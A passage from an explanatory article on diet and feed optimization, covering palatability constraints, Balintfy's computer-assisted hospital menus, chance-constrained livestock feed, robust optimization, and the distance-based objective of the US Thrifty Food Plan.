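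Victor Smith also used "Stigler gap" in a second sense, for the difference between the price of a food and the value of the nutrients in it. For example, adding a dollar's worth of sirloin steak to Stigler's diet raises its cost by 92 cents, which is the steak's gap. These gaps hold only for small amounts, so adding up the gaps of the foods in a whole palatable diet does not give its cost.

The alternative to these constraints is to put taste in the objective. *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* (1979) proposed measuring how people's liking for a food depends on how often they eat it, and maximizing total preference within a food budget and a set of dietary requirements. The "cost of decent subsistence" is the budget at which changing the calorie requirement by one calorie would no longer affect total preference. This method replaces the modeller's opinion about sugar with data on what eaters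 like, but someone has to collect the data, and the problem is no longer linear.

### Limits that cannot all hold

Every added constraint removes some diets from the feasible set, and eventually none may be left. Locks's model may have come close to that point. According to a footnote, the minimum of 120 servings of bread and cereal, together with the other constraints, forces exactly 120 servings, which "could be unreasonable". If every feasible diet, and not just the cheapest, has exactly 120 servings, a minimum of 121 would have left no solution.

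The packaged dinners of Fourer and colleagues are a simple example of this. In the version that had no solution, the diet had to include 2 to 10 packages of each dinner and supply 700 points of vitamin B2 without exceeding 40,000 milligrams of sodium.

Two packages of each of the eight dinners contain 18,290 milligrams of sodium and 220 points of vitamin B2. The packages that supply the remaining 480 points can add at most 21,710 milligrams of sodium. Ham has the least sodium for its B2, followed by meat loaf, beef, and macaroni and cheese. Raising ham, meat loaf and beef to 10 packages each adds 320 points and 16,896 milligrams. That leaves room for about four more packages of macaroni and cheese, which add 61 points. The total is 601 points, the same figure at which the solver stopped. No other combination within the limits supplies more B2, and supplying 700 points would take at least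 48,186 milligrams of sodium.

These eight products can make a week of dinners that is varied or low in sodium, but not both. With the limits on packages and no sodium limit, the cheapest menu costs $101.01 and contains about 59,400 milligrams of sodium. With the sodium and calorie limits and no limits on packages, the cheapest menu costs $101.75 and consists of about 43 packages of meat loaf and 6 of ham.

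Even when a solution exists, limits can add much more to the cost together than separately. After Fourer and colleagues raised the sodium limit to 50,000 milligrams, that limit and the calorie range alone would have added $1.80 to the original $88.20, and the limits on packages alone would have added $12.81. Together they added $29.86, about twice the sum of those two amounts, because the package limits require some salty dinners and cap the cheap dinners that could make up for them.

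Turkey is the clearest case. A turkey dinner sells for $2.49, but according to the solver's output, requiring one more would raise the menu's total cost by $2.73, even though the turkey provides some of the vitamins. Turkey is high in sodium and low in vitamin B2. To stay within the sodium limit, about two packages of spaghetti have to be replaced with 1.3 packages of beef, which has less sodium but costs $1.20 more per package.

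The cost of a palatability constraint therefore depends on the other constraints in the model. The same two turkey dinners add variety fairly cheaply, but they become expensive when the model also limits salt.

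## Balintfy's hospital menus: choosing dishes instead of ingredients

Locks's second diet had 68 foods, but a cook would still have had to work out what to make from them. Joseph Balintfy, an operations researcher at Tulane University in New Orleans, had pointed to this problem in 1964. He thought diet models had failed in practice because they generally left out cooking. Menu planners choose dishes such as beef stew, while the solution to a diet problem is a list of amounts of ingredients such as beef and carrots.

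Balintfy therefore made each variable a dish with a fixed recipe. If people already accept the recipe, the dish is palatable by itself. The model then only has to control which dishes make up a day's meals and how soon each dish is repeated.

### One dish from each course

Balintfy divided the day's food, not counting bread and drinks, into 15 courses. Dinner, for example, could have an appetizer, an entrée, a starch, a vegetable, a salad and a dessert. Every dish belongs to one course. Let xⱼ be 1 if dish j is on the day's menu and 0 otherwise. As in Stigler's problem, the program minimizes total cost subject to minimums for nine nutrients, but costs and nutrients are now counted per serving of a dish. The xⱼ in each course must also add up to 1, so the menu has exactly one dish from each course.

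This rules out the worst absurdities of the earlier diets. Every feasible menu has 15 dishes, and nobody gets more than one serving of any of them. Flour is still cheap, but it can appear on the menu only as part of a pie or some other dish.

Without a further rule, though, the program would print the same menu every day until prices changed. Balintfy gave each dish a waiting time, based on how often people said they wanted to eat it. Once a dish was on the menu, the program left it out for that many days. Balintfy had found that people wanted their favourite dishes more often, and that how much they liked a dish and how often they wanted it were linked closely enough for waiting times to stand in for preferences. The program planned the days in order, so it could keep servings of the same dish apart. Locks later turned such waiting times into monthly caps, which lost this spacing.

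Each course needs enough dishes to cover the days between repeats. A dish that may appear once in r days can fill 1/r of the days, and these fractions must add up to at least 1 for each course. Balintfy aimed for a total of about 3.5, equivalent to 35 entrées that may each appear once in ten days. A total of exactly 1 may not be enough. For example, if three dishes may appear every second, third and sixth day, their fractions add up to 1, but the first two will eventually fall on the same day, leaving another day without a dish.

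Planning one day at a time can also raise the total cost, because Monday's cheapest menu may use up a dish that would have saved more money on Thursday. *A Procedural Guide for Establishing an Electronic Data Processing System* (Brewer, 1967) describes another Tulane model that covers the whole period at once. It gives the number of times to serve each dish, and a dietician has to arrange the servings into meals.

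In both models, everyone eats the same menu. If patients can choose between dishes, the planner can no longer guarantee what nutrients any one patient will get.

### Swapping one dish at a time

With 200 dishes spread evenly over 15 courses, a single day has about 75 quadrillion possible menus. Exact methods for whole-number problems took too much computing time in 1964. Ordinary linear programming came close, since on average less than a quarter of the dishes in its solutions were fractional. This is again because there are few constraints. At a vertex, each binding nutrient constraint can split at most one course between dishes, so with nine nutrients at least six of the 15 courses have a single whole dish. But the standard programs were too slow to run for every day of a menu, and Balintfy wanted each answer within about a minute.

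His own method starts with the cheapest available dish in every course. This menu usually falls short on some nutrients. The program finds the nutrient with the largest shortfall and makes the swap within a course that adds more of it at the lowest extra cost per unit. It repeats this until the menu meets every requirement. Then it keeps making the swap that lowers the cost most without causing a new shortfall, until no such swap is left.

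To see how this can go wrong, suppose a two-course lunch needs 18 grams of protein. Pasta costs 20 cents and has 12 grams, and stew costs 30 cents and has 25. For dessert, fruit costs 5 cents and has 1 gram, and custard costs 9 cents and has 6. The program starts with pasta and fruit, which have only 13 grams. Stew adds protein at about 0.77 cents a gram and custard at 0.80, so the program replaces pasta with stew, and the lunch costs 35 cents. Pasta and custard would have supplied exactly 18 grams for 29 cents, but reaching them from stew and fruit takes two swaps at once, and the program tries only one at a time.

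Balintfy accepted such misses in exchange for speed. In his test, he compared the program's menus with the fractional solutions, which no whole-dish menu can beat, and concluded that it had found the true optimum on at least 10 of 14 days.

### Two weeks at a New Orleans hospital

The test used the menus of Touro Infirmary, a hospital in New Orleans. Its existing two-week menu cost an average of 82.86 cents a day for raw food, without bread and drinks. The computer's menus cost 58.55 cents, or 29 percent less. They also met all nine nutrient requirements every day, while the hospital's menus were short of calories or B vitamins on 6 of the 14 days.

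The shortfalls were less serious than they sound because, according to Brewer, the hospital's menus met the requirements over the two weeks as a whole. A daily minimum matters most for nutrients that the body does not store well, such as vitamin C, which is Brewer's example. Brewer gives the saving as 27 cents a day, slightly more than the difference between Balintfy's two averages.

The saving of 24 cents per patient per day would come to about $35,000 a year in a 400-bed hospital if the beds were always full. Balintfy and a colleague argued that in a larger hospital, the savings could justify a medium-sized computer for menus alone, even if it stood idle 90 percent of the time.

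But the comparison covered only cost and nutrients. A dietician can reasonably spend more on a dish because patients like it, and the test did not measure how much of the 24 cents went toward things patients would miss.

Brewer describes a later experiment by Balintfy and a colleague named Nebel, in which sixteen dieticians each planned a week of economical menus from a list of 200 dishes, first by themselves and then with the computer. A panel of dietary experts rated a sample of the menus without seeing their cost or nutrient content. The computer-assisted menus were significantly cheaper. The panel was generally pleased with them but preferred the menus the dieticians had planned alone, which were also more nutritious overall.

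All the menus drew on the same recipes, so the panel's preference must have come from which dishes the dieticians picked and how they combined them. Balintfy and Nebel concluded that computer-assisted menus could be acceptable to patients, but the panelists were experts, and patients may have judged differently.

### The dietician's review

Balintfy expected some of the computer's menus to look wrong to a dietician. He thought that computers would be unable to judge taste for some time, and that better programming would reduce the number of bad menus without eliminating them. So he designed the program for a dietician, who would make the final decision.

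The program printed each day's menu, and the dietician could accept it or type in a different dish, such as fish on a Friday. If the change upset the balance of nutrients, the program went through its swaps again and printed a revised menu. It moved on to the next day only after the dietician had accepted the menu. Anne Dantzig had also picked the good ideas from a computer's menus, but nothing recalculated the nutrients after she changed the menus.

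This arrangement makes sense because few people can keep track of nine nutrients across 15 dishes, while a dietician can see at a glance that a dinner looks unpleasant without having to state a general rule. The program also has to be fast, since nobody would try several alternatives if each took an hour. In the experiment with the 16 dieticians, it made a significant difference whether the menu appeared on the typewriter in front of them or on a printer fifteen feet away. Practice also helped experienced users get cheaper menus.

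However, a correction changed only that day's menu, so a combination the dietician disliked could appear again once the waiting times had passed. In *An Artificial Intelligence System for Computer-Assisted Menu Planning*, Petot, Marling and Sterling (1998) tried to put more of the dietician's judgment into software by modelling how an expert dietician reasons.

A dietician is also unlikely to notice a wrong number behind a normal-looking dish, and dishes need more data than raw foods do. The Tulane researchers had to combine purchase invoices, recipes and nutrient tables, which used different names and units for the same foods and described them in different states. An invoice gives the weight of potatoes with their skins, a recipe may give the weight after peeling, and a nutrient table may list them cooked. The researchers worked out a yield for each step, meaning the share of the weight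 that remains after it. If peeling leaves 80 percent of the weight and cooking leaves 90 percent of that, 100 grams on the plate require 139 grams from the shop. An error in a yield can make every dish with that ingredient look too cheap or too nutritious, and the program will then favour those dishes, much as Dantzig's program favoured vinegar.

### CAMP and the pale yellow dinner

Balintfy developed the program into a system called CAMP (Computer Assisted Menu Planning), which IBM distributed through its library of contributed programs. CAMP added compatibility constraints to keep dishes that do not belong together out of the same meal. HSOR's *CAMP (Computer Assisted Menu Planning)*, a short case study, gives the example of fish with mashed potatoes and squash, which is cheap and nutritious but entirely pale yellow.

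Rules against such meals are easy to write when every variable is 0 or 1. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for the fish, the potatoes and the squash, then x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2 allows any two but not all three. It takes more work to think of the rules, or to record the colour, flavour and texture of several hundred dishes so that a general rule can refer to them.

Balintfy's *A Mathematical Programming System for Food Management Applications* (1975) reports that CAMP reduced food costs by 10 to 15 percent in the first four hospitals to use it, while meeting their standards for nutrition and acceptability. That is between a third and a half of the saving in the 1964 test. The hospitals were different and may have had less to save, but the added constraints and the dieticians' changes probably account for some of the drop. If so, the lower figure is more useful, because it shows the saving on meals that people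 were willing to serve.

Later reports from hospitals, colleges, schools and prisons put the savings at 5 to 34 percent. These were published successes, and institutions that abandoned the system had little reason to write about it.

Balintfy and Dahiya (1973), in *Statistical Estimation of the Coefficient of Pairwise Compatibility for Menu Items*, proposed measuring the compatibility of dishes from what people choose in a cafeteria or from a hospital menu. If 30 percent of all diners take peas, but 45 percent of those who take lamb do, the compatibility of peas with lamb is the difference, 0.15. A negative number means people tend to avoid the combination. This method replaces a dietician's opinion with a record of choices, but it covers only two dishes at a time, a limit Balintfy and Dahiya called arbitrary. Fish, potatoes and squash, for example, might be popular in every pair but unappealing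 when all three are served together.

The problem is still open. In *Using diet optimization and machine learning* (2025), van Wonderen, Gerdessen and colleagues scored how well a substitute food goes with the rest of a meal, based on meals recorded in an American nutrition survey. The usual method picks substitutes from the same food group. Compared with that method, theirs gave either better nutrition or more acceptable substitutes, depending on how finely the usual method divided the groups. Their score adds up values for pairs of foods, so it too could miss three foods that go badly together even though each pair goes well.

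### Putting preference into the objective

CAMP still selected the cheapest suitable dishes available. Its waiting times prevented a dish from being repeated too soon, but didn't make the program choose a favourite that cost a few cents more. In the 1970s Balintfy, by then at the University of Massachusetts, began to maximize preference instead and moved cost into the constraints.

Balintfy needed to know how liking for a dish depends on how often people eat it. Balintfy, Duffy and Sinha reported in *Modeling Food Preferences Over Time* (1974) that most people expect to like a dish more the longer they have gone without it, with each further day adding less. Serving a dish more often in a month therefore gives people more servings to enjoy, but they enjoy each one less because it follows sooner after the last. As the number of servings increases, total enjoyment rises to a peak, which economists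 call the bliss point, and then falls.

In an article for Naval Research Reviews (1974), Balintfy explained that three questions per dish are enough to draw the curve: how often the person would like to eat the dish, how much they would like it at that frequency, and how much they would like it after about a year without it. The model maximizes the sum of these curves, subject to the number of meals and the nutrient requirements.

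The curves make the problem nonlinear, which removes a basic cause of the extreme diets. Each extra serving of a dish adds less than the one before, so another dish becomes the better choice even if no one sets a limit on servings.

Balintfy tried the model on the menu for Skylab, the American space station. NASA had 72 specially prepared dishes, and its medical experiments required keeping the astronauts' intake of four minerals near fixed levels. The table shows the results for astronaut Joseph Kerwin's dinner entrées over 28 days. The dishes favoured under the tightest nutrient limits come first.

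| Entrée | Servings he wanted | Best 28 dinners | Nutrients within 20% of target | Nutrients within 10% of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken and rice | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Veal with barbecue sauce | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Pork with scalloped potatoes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Chicken with gravy | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Prime rib | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Pork loin with dressing and gravy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Filet mignon | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
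| Turkey with gravy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lobster Newburg | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

Kerwin's answers added up to 38 dinners, so the model had to drop ten. It removed the servings he would miss least, so chicken and rice fell from four servings to one, while filet mignon lost only one of nine.

Holding the nutrients within 20 percent of their targets lowered Kerwin's total preference by about another 7 percent. Tightening the range to 10 percent almost reversed the menu, cutting filet mignon to a single serving and raising chicken and rice to seven, when he wanted four. Three other dishes also exceeded his bliss points. The objective reflected his wishes as closely as a questionnaire could, but such tight constraints left it little influence over the menu. Balintfy's remedy was to loosen the nutrient limits and make up the difference with supplements, as NASA did for the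 astronauts.

The Skylab model had no budget, and Balintfy added one in *The Cost of Decent Subsistence*. People on a very small budget have to give up foods they like for cheap, filling ones to get enough calories. This sacrifice shrinks as the budget grows, and the cost of decent subsistence is the budget at which it disappears. Balintfy estimated this budget from government data on food groups for two periods ten years apart. It rose slightly faster than food prices and depended strongly on the nutritional requirements, and therefore still on experts' views on nutrition.

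Questioning one astronaut is also much easier than planning for a whole hospital. People's curves differ, and a kitchen cannot cook a separate menu for each of them. If half the patients love liver and the other half hate it, an average curve describes none of them. Someone has to decide how to group the patients or how many choices to offer. Balintfy wrote in Naval Research Reviews that only a lack of reliable data was delaying larger versions of the model.

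Another obstacle he described in the same article was that most food managers were proud of their menus and did not want a computer to change them. They wanted it to calculate how much food to buy for their existing menus and what the meals would cost if prices changed. Balintfy considered this a reasonable request, partly because it required the same records as his models.

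## Animal feed: when a constraint holds only on average

Farm animals are easier to feed than hospital patients because a cow or a chicken will eat the same mix every day. A feed maker therefore needs few rules about variety, and a mix that would be absurd as a human diet can be acceptable as cheap feed. Budu (2001), in *Economic Feasibility of Processing Food Waste and Incorporating Processed Food Waste Products*, credits Waugh with applying linear programming to livestock feed in 1951 and calls feed one of the method's most widely used applications. *Linear Programming Feed Manufacturing*, an IBM manual for the industry, works out a ration for broiler chickens from 18 ingredients and 18 requirements, and puts the possible saving at up to $4 a ton.

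Feed mixes can fail even when the model includes every necessary constraint. Nutrient tables usually give an average for each ingredient, but the protein in barley varies from load to load. A program that uses the averages ensures only that the average batch is adequate.

### Why half the batches fall short

In an invented example, a mill makes feed from two ingredients. Grain costs $200 a ton and averages 10 percent protein. Protein meal costs $500 a ton and averages 40 percent. The feed must contain at least 19 percent protein. If x is the share of meal, the average protein content is 10 + 30x percent and the cost is 200 + 300x dollars a ton. Because meal costs more than grain, the cheapest mix uses just enough meal to average 19 percent protein. That mix is 30 percent meal and 70 percent grain, and it costs $290 a ton.

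Now suppose that the protein content varies from batch to batch. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 1 percentage point for grain and 4 for meal. If the two vary independently and each follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the protein content of the mix is also normal. Its standard deviation is

√((0.7 × 1)² + (0.3 × 4)²) ≈ 1.39 points.

The average is exactly 19 percent, so half the batches have less than that. Nearly a quarter have less than 18 percent.

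Half the batches fall short because protein content varies symmetrically around its average, and the standard deviation affects only how far short they fall. A miller who used 35 percent meal out of habit would produce feed averaging 20.5 percent protein, and only about one batch in six would fall short. That surplus protects the animals even if nobody intended it to. The linear program removes it because it costs money and isn't needed to meet the requirement on average.

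With several binding requirements, a batch is less likely to meet them all. If five nutrients were all exactly at their minimums on average and varied independently, only one batch in 32 would meet all five. Errors in the averages matter too, because the program favours ingredients whose listed values are too favourable, as it did with Dantzig's vinegar. If the mill's table listed the meal at 41 percent protein instead of the true 40, the program would use slightly less meal, and about 58 percent of batches would fall short of the protein minimum.

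Animals also vary in what they need. Budu cites a 1980 analysis by Black and Hlubik, who pointed out that a ration designed for the average animal leaves half the animals without enough.

### The price of reliability

A normally distributed quantity is more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average only 5 percent of the time. To have enough protein in 95 percent of batches, the mill therefore needs

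average protein content − 1.645 × standard deviation ≥ 19.

This is a chance constraint, a requirement that must hold with at least a stated probability. For the two ingredients it becomes

10 + 30x − 1.645 √((1 − x)² + 16x²) ≥ 19.

The smallest x that satisfies it is about 0.392, so the new mix is 39.2 percent meal and 60.8 percent grain. It costs $317.68 a ton, 9.5 percent more than before, and averages 21.8 percent protein. The standard deviation has risen to 1.68 points because meal is the more variable ingredient, so some of the extra protein only offsets the variation the extra meal adds.

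The mill can choose a different level of reliability by changing the 1.645.

| Batches with enough protein | Share of meal | Average protein | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.0% | 19.0% | $290 |
| 80% | 34.3% | 20.3% | $303 |
| 95% | 39.2% | 21.8% | $318 |
| 99% | 44.4% | 23.3% | $333 |
| 99.9% | 52.0% | 25.6% | $356 |

The first $13 reduces the share of bad batches by 30 percentage points, while the last $23 reduces it by less than one. *Quadratic Programming for Least-Cost Feed Formulations under Probabilistic Protein Constraints* (Chen, 1973) developed a way to solve such problems. According to Budu, each increase in the cost of Chen's poultry ration also added less to the probability of success than the one before.

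The square root means that the problem is no longer a linear program, and its optimum need not be a vertex. It also makes variety useful for reasons other than taste. Suppose the mill can buy two protein meals with the same price and average protein content, each with a standard deviation of 4 points. In a linear program, a blend of the two is no better than either one alone. But if the meals vary independently, an equal blend has a standard deviation of only 2.8 points, so the mill needs less surplus protein.

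Independence is a strong assumption, since one bad season could lower the protein in several crops at once. If the protein in grain and meal always rose and fell together, the mix designed for 95 percent reliability would have enough of it in only about 90 percent of batches.

### From heating oil to cattle feed

Chance constraints began with Charnes, Cooper and Symonds's *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958), which planned heating-oil production without knowing how cold the winter would be. In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall that they first modelled the problem as a game against nature, which meant preparing for the worst weather nature could choose. They decided that "clairvoyant malevolence" was a poor description of weather.

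The oil company's policy was to meet all demand, but in some winters demand could exceed what it could supply, as had already happened several times. A constraint that had to hold in every possible winter would have made the problem infeasible. The planners needed a way to write a policy that holds almost always, and Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) gave the method its name.

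Van de Panne and Popp applied it to feed in *Minimum-Cost Cattle Feed Under Probabilistic Protein Constraints* (1963). Their example had four ingredients and required at least 21 percent protein and 5 percent fat. Bracken and McCormick's *Selected Applications of Nonlinear Programming* (1968) reprints the data and both solutions. The standard deviations below are the square roots of the printed variances.

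| Ingredient | Protein, average | Protein, standard deviation | Fat | Guilders per ton | Share using averages | Share at 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 12.0% | 0.53 | 2.3% | 24.55 | 68.5% | 63.6% |
| Oats | 11.9% | 0.44 | 5.6% | 26.75 | 1.3% | none |
| Sesame flakes | 41.8% | 4.53 | 11.1% | 39.00 | 30.2% | 31.3% |
| Groundnut meal | 52.1% | 0.79 | 1.3% | 40.50 | none | 5.2% |
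| Cost of mix | | | | | 28.94 | 29.89 |

Raising the reliability from 50 to 95 percent costs 0.95 guilders a ton, or 3.3 percent. The average protein content rises from 21 to about 23.4 percent.

The share of sesame flakes rises, which is surprising because they cause nearly all the variation in protein. Groundnut meal has more protein, its protein content varies far less, and it costs only slightly more. But it has very little fat, and both mixes contain only the minimum fat required. When groundnut meal replaces barley and oats, the mix needs more sesame to keep the fat at 5 percent. Without the fat requirement, the cheapest mix would contain only barley and groundnut meal, and 95 percent reliability would add only 0.29 guilders to the cost. The fat requirement therefore accounts for most of the cost of reliable protein in this example.

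The model also treats fat content as constant. If fat varies symmetrically around its average, half the batches of the "reliable" feed still have too little fat, because a chance constraint protects only the nutrient it covers. Even with separate 95 percent constraints on five nutrients that vary independently, only about 77 percent of batches would meet all five. Budu cites St-Pierre and Harvey (1986) for a version that sets one probability of meeting several requirements together.

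### Safety margins

Many feed makers could avoid the square root by using a safety margin. They can raise the requirement, or enter each ingredient with somewhat less of the nutrient than it contains on average. Either way, the problem remains a linear program.

This works with the right margin. If van de Panne and Popp's linear program had required an average of 23.4 percent protein instead of 21, it would have produced their 95 percent mix. But the right margin depends on how much the mix's protein content varies, which nobody knows until they have run the program.

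In the invented example, the original mix has a standard deviation of 1.39 points, which suggests a margin of 1.645 × 1.39, or about 2.3 points. The program then adds meal, which makes the mix more variable, so only 92 percent of batches have enough protein. The mill could recalculate the margin and solve the problem again until the margin stops changing. But with a longer list of ingredients, the program still wouldn't account for the smaller margin that a steadier ingredient would allow.

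Lowering the protein figure for every ingredient by 1.645 standard deviations has the opposite fault. Grain then counts as 8.4 percent protein and meal as 33.4 percent. The cheapest mix costs $327 and has enough protein in 98 percent of batches, so the mill pays about $10 a ton for more reliability than it required. The method allows for every ingredient being poor at the same time, but a bad load of one will often coincide with a good load of another. Rahman and Bender proposed a linear approximation of this kind in 1971, and Budu notes that its error grows with the variance.

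*Least-cost ration formulations for Holstein dairy heifers* compares ways to supply enough protein, with 80 percent probability, to a heifer gaining 800 grams a day. Modelling the variation directly cost an average of 3.5 percent more than the plain linear program. The two simpler methods supplied more surplus protein and cost more: raising the requirement added 5.5 percent, and using a safety margin added 7.6 percent. Budu also reports that D'Alfonso and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for poultry in 1992, and that the feed company Agway adopted chance constraints because of that research.

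The cost of reliability varies a great deal with the ingredients. The Poultry Site's *Estimating Crude Protein Variability and Savings of Broiler Feeds Using Microsoft Excel* gives an example in which raising the share of batches that meet the requirement from 50 to 80 percent increases feed cost by 20 percent. The increase was only 3.5 percent for heifers and 4.4 percent in the invented example, so a mill would have to do the calculation with its own data.

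The same guide describes a way to reduce the variation itself. A mill can use near-infrared equipment to quickly estimate the protein in each delivery, then store above-average and below-average loads in separate bins. For a normally distributed ingredient, the standard deviation within each bin is about 40 percent lower than in the unsorted supply. The mill can also add less meal to grain from the higher-protein bin.

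### Errors of a tenth of a percent

Feed ingredients can vary by several percent or more. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) investigates whether much smaller errors can spoil a solution, using 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) explains the procedure. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski did not change the coefficients in equations, or simple numbers such as 1 or ½, which probably describe the structure of a problem. They treated numbers such as 8.598819 as measurements or forecasts, and changed them at random by up to 0.01 percent without solving the problem again.

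In 13 of the 90 problems, the old optimum now violated some constraint by more than 50 percent of the required amount. The violation exceeded 100 percent in six of these and reached 210,000 percent in the problem PILOT4 (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, *Robust Optimization*, 2009).

They print one constraint of PILOT4 in full, and the arithmetic shows how this can happen. At the optimum, the constraint subtracts about 104,935 from about 104,958, which leaves just the required 23.4. If every uncertain coefficient is off by 0.1 percent in the worst direction, the subtracted total rises by 105, about four and a half times the requirement. With random errors of up to 0.1 percent, the solution violates the constraint half the time, as half the feed batches fall short. In 18 percent of cases, the shortfall is more than one and a half times the requirement. The 2002 article gives the same results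 for errors of 0.01 percent, but the printed coefficients show 0.1 percent is correct.

A nutrient minimum is much less sensitive to small errors, because the foods in a diet only add nutrients. If every figure for protein is 0.1 percent too high, the diet has 0.1 percent too little protein, which does no harm. Small changes can still alter which foods are in the optimal diet, as a slightly lower price for evaporated milk would have done in Stigler's problem, but they hardly affect the total cost. Feed can fall short of a minimum because its ingredients vary a lot, whereas PILOT4 magnifies tiny errors.

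Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's remedy, robust optimization, requires a solution to satisfy every constraint for all data within a chosen range. Protecting the NETLIB problems against errors of 0.1 percent never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent. These problems evidently had other solutions almost as good as the optimum and much safer. Protecting against larger errors could worsen the objective more.

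This approach returns to the worst-case planning that Charnes and Cooper had rejected for heating oil. Ben-Tal and colleagues defend it by arguing that people often don't know the probabilities, and that a guarantee of success in 95 percent of cases means less to someone who makes a decision only once, such as a person with a single pension. A feed mill is better placed to use probabilities because it can measure its ingredients and makes many batches. But the 95 percent refers to batches, and a flock that eats from one bad batch for weeks doesn't benefit from the good ones.

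## Later food plans that stay close to what people eat

Unlike cattle, which eat whatever mix meets the constraints, people compare a new diet with the one they know. Many recent planners have therefore changed the objective to finding the adequate diet that differs least from what people already eat, with cost, nutrition or greenhouse gas emissions as constraints. Baungaard, Aceves-Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Application of acceptability in dietary optimisation models*, reviewed 49 diet models published since 2013 and found that 31 minimized this difference. The US government uses the same idea in the Thrifty Food Plan, which determines how much food aid poor families can receive.

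### Measuring the distance

Let oⱼ be the observed amount of food j, usually an average from a national survey, and let vⱼ be a weight that sets how much a change in that food counts. A common version of the problem is to

minimize v₁(x₁ − o₁)² + v₂(x₂ − o₂)² + … + vₙ(xₙ − oₙ)²

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ B and the usual nutrient limits,

where B is the budget. The squares make this a quadratic program instead of a linear one, so its optimum need not be a vertex.

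An invented example with two foods shows how staying close to what people eat differs from minimizing cost. Someone eats 2 servings of beans and 6 pears a week. A serving of beans has 10 grams of fibre and costs 40 cents, while a pear has 5 grams and costs 80 cents. The week's beans and pears supply 50 grams for $5.60. The person needs 100 grams from these two foods, and the best diet for reaching that amount depends on what the program minimizes.

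| What the program minimizes | Servings of beans | Pears | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 0 | $4.00 |
| Total change in servings | 7 | 6 | $7.60 |
| Sum of squared changes | 6 | 8 | $8.80 |
| Total percentage change | 2 | 16 | $13.60 |

The cheapest diet drops pears. Minimizing the total change in servings keeps all six pears and adds five servings of beans, because beans supply more fibre per serving. This version is still a linear program, since each change can be written as an increase minus a decrease, both at least zero, and the objective is the sum of all the increases and decreases. Like other linear programs, it tends to concentrate the change in a few foods.

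Squaring the differences spreads the change across more foods. One extra serving of beans adds 1 to the objective, but five extra servings add 25, so it becomes better to add some pears as well. Baungaard and colleagues describe the same pattern in published models, where absolute differences lead to fewer and larger changes than squared ones.

They also suggest that percentage differences give smaller, more proportional adjustments, but this isn't guaranteed. In the example, ten more pears are an increase of 167 percent and five more servings of beans are an increase of 250 percent, so the program adds only pears and ends with more than two a day. A large change in a food that people already eat a lot of can be a relatively small percentage difference.

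The budget can matter more than any of these choices. If the person can spend only the $5.60 they spend now, the diet with the smallest squared change has about 8.7 servings of beans and 2.7 pears. With $4.00, it has 10 servings of beans and no pears, which is the cheapest diet again. No other diet with enough fibre costs $4.00 or less, so every objective gives the same result.

### How the Thrifty Food Plan changed

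The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food. By law, its maximum benefit depends on the cost of the Thrifty Food Plan each June for a man, a woman and two children of primary school age. The plan lists weekly amounts of food that make up a healthy diet at home. USDA has published food plans since 1894, and Foytik's comparison in the 1970s used one of the more expensive ones.

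Every edition of the Thrifty Food Plan since 1975 has come from an optimization model. USDA revised the plan in 1983, 1999, 2006 and 2021, and the revisions before 2021 kept its cost the same after adjusting for inflation. That limit sometimes made it impossible to meet all the nutrition rules. Van Dooren (2018) reports in *A Review of the Use of Linear Programming to Optimize Diets* that none of the 2006 food baskets could meet the sodium guideline, so USDA set separate sodium limits for each age and sex.

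The 2006 model also used a more complicated measure of distance. Babb, Knudsen and Robeson (2019), in *A critique of the objective function*, tried three simpler ones, including the sum of squared differences and the sum of absolute differences. The 2021 edition adopted weighted squared differences because, according to *An Analysis of the Affordability of Harvard, Mediterranean and DASH Eating Patterns* (2025), squared differences are mathematically better behaved and more likely to lead to a stable solution.

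According to the same analysis, USDA increased the number of food categories in the new model from 45 to 95, but the objective still measures distance over the old 45. The cost used for benefits comes from the 95. The two sets of categories generally give different costs, and the cost from the 45 is usually higher.

The observed diet in the 2021 objective is the average diet of Americans who eat relatively healthily, which keeps some of the nation's worse habits out of the target. Practicality limits then keep the amounts close to what people eat, and some of these limits required human judgment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the revision in 2022, and GAO's *Thrifty Food Plan* gives an example of USDA manually adjusting the constraints.

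A 2018 law had required USDA to update the plan using current prices, food composition, eating patterns and dietary guidance, without requiring the cost to stay the same. USDA raised the cost target until an adequate diet became feasible, according to teaching material on the model from Tufts University (2025). The updated plan cost $27.60 a day for the family of four in June 2021, and the maximum SNAP benefit rose by an average of 21 percent.

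### What the distance objective decides

In the example, raising the budget until some diet became feasible, and then stopping, led to ten servings of beans. This procedure finds roughly the lowest cost at which a diet can meet all the constraints. Few diets fit that budget, which limits the objective's effect, so the 2021 plan is closer to a minimum-cost diet than its formula suggests.

Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model in *Variations on the Thrifty Food Plan* and reached a similar conclusion. Their version selected only 29 of 97 food categories and differed greatly from what people eat. The cost and food-group constraints influenced the result more than the objective did. Because the constraints are measured in different units, they compared the effects of a percentage change in each limit, a measure related to the shadow price. The budget had the largest effect, followed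 by calories, vitamin E and some food groups, such as dairy. Loosening the dairy requirement would allow a cheaper plan, but a plan closer to current diets would cost more.

An experiment for USDA shows directly what happens when the budget is more than enough. In *A Feasibility Assessment of Alternative Approaches for Reevaluating the Thrifty Food Plan*, Bardin, Kranker and colleagues (2026) replaced the plan's detailed nutrition rules with a requirement for a perfect score on the Healthy Eating Index, which rates from 0 to 100 how well a set of foods matches official advice. They kept the calorie requirement and the practicality limits. The table gives some of the daily amounts for the family of four, with the categories combined and the two lower totals calculated from the printed spending shares.

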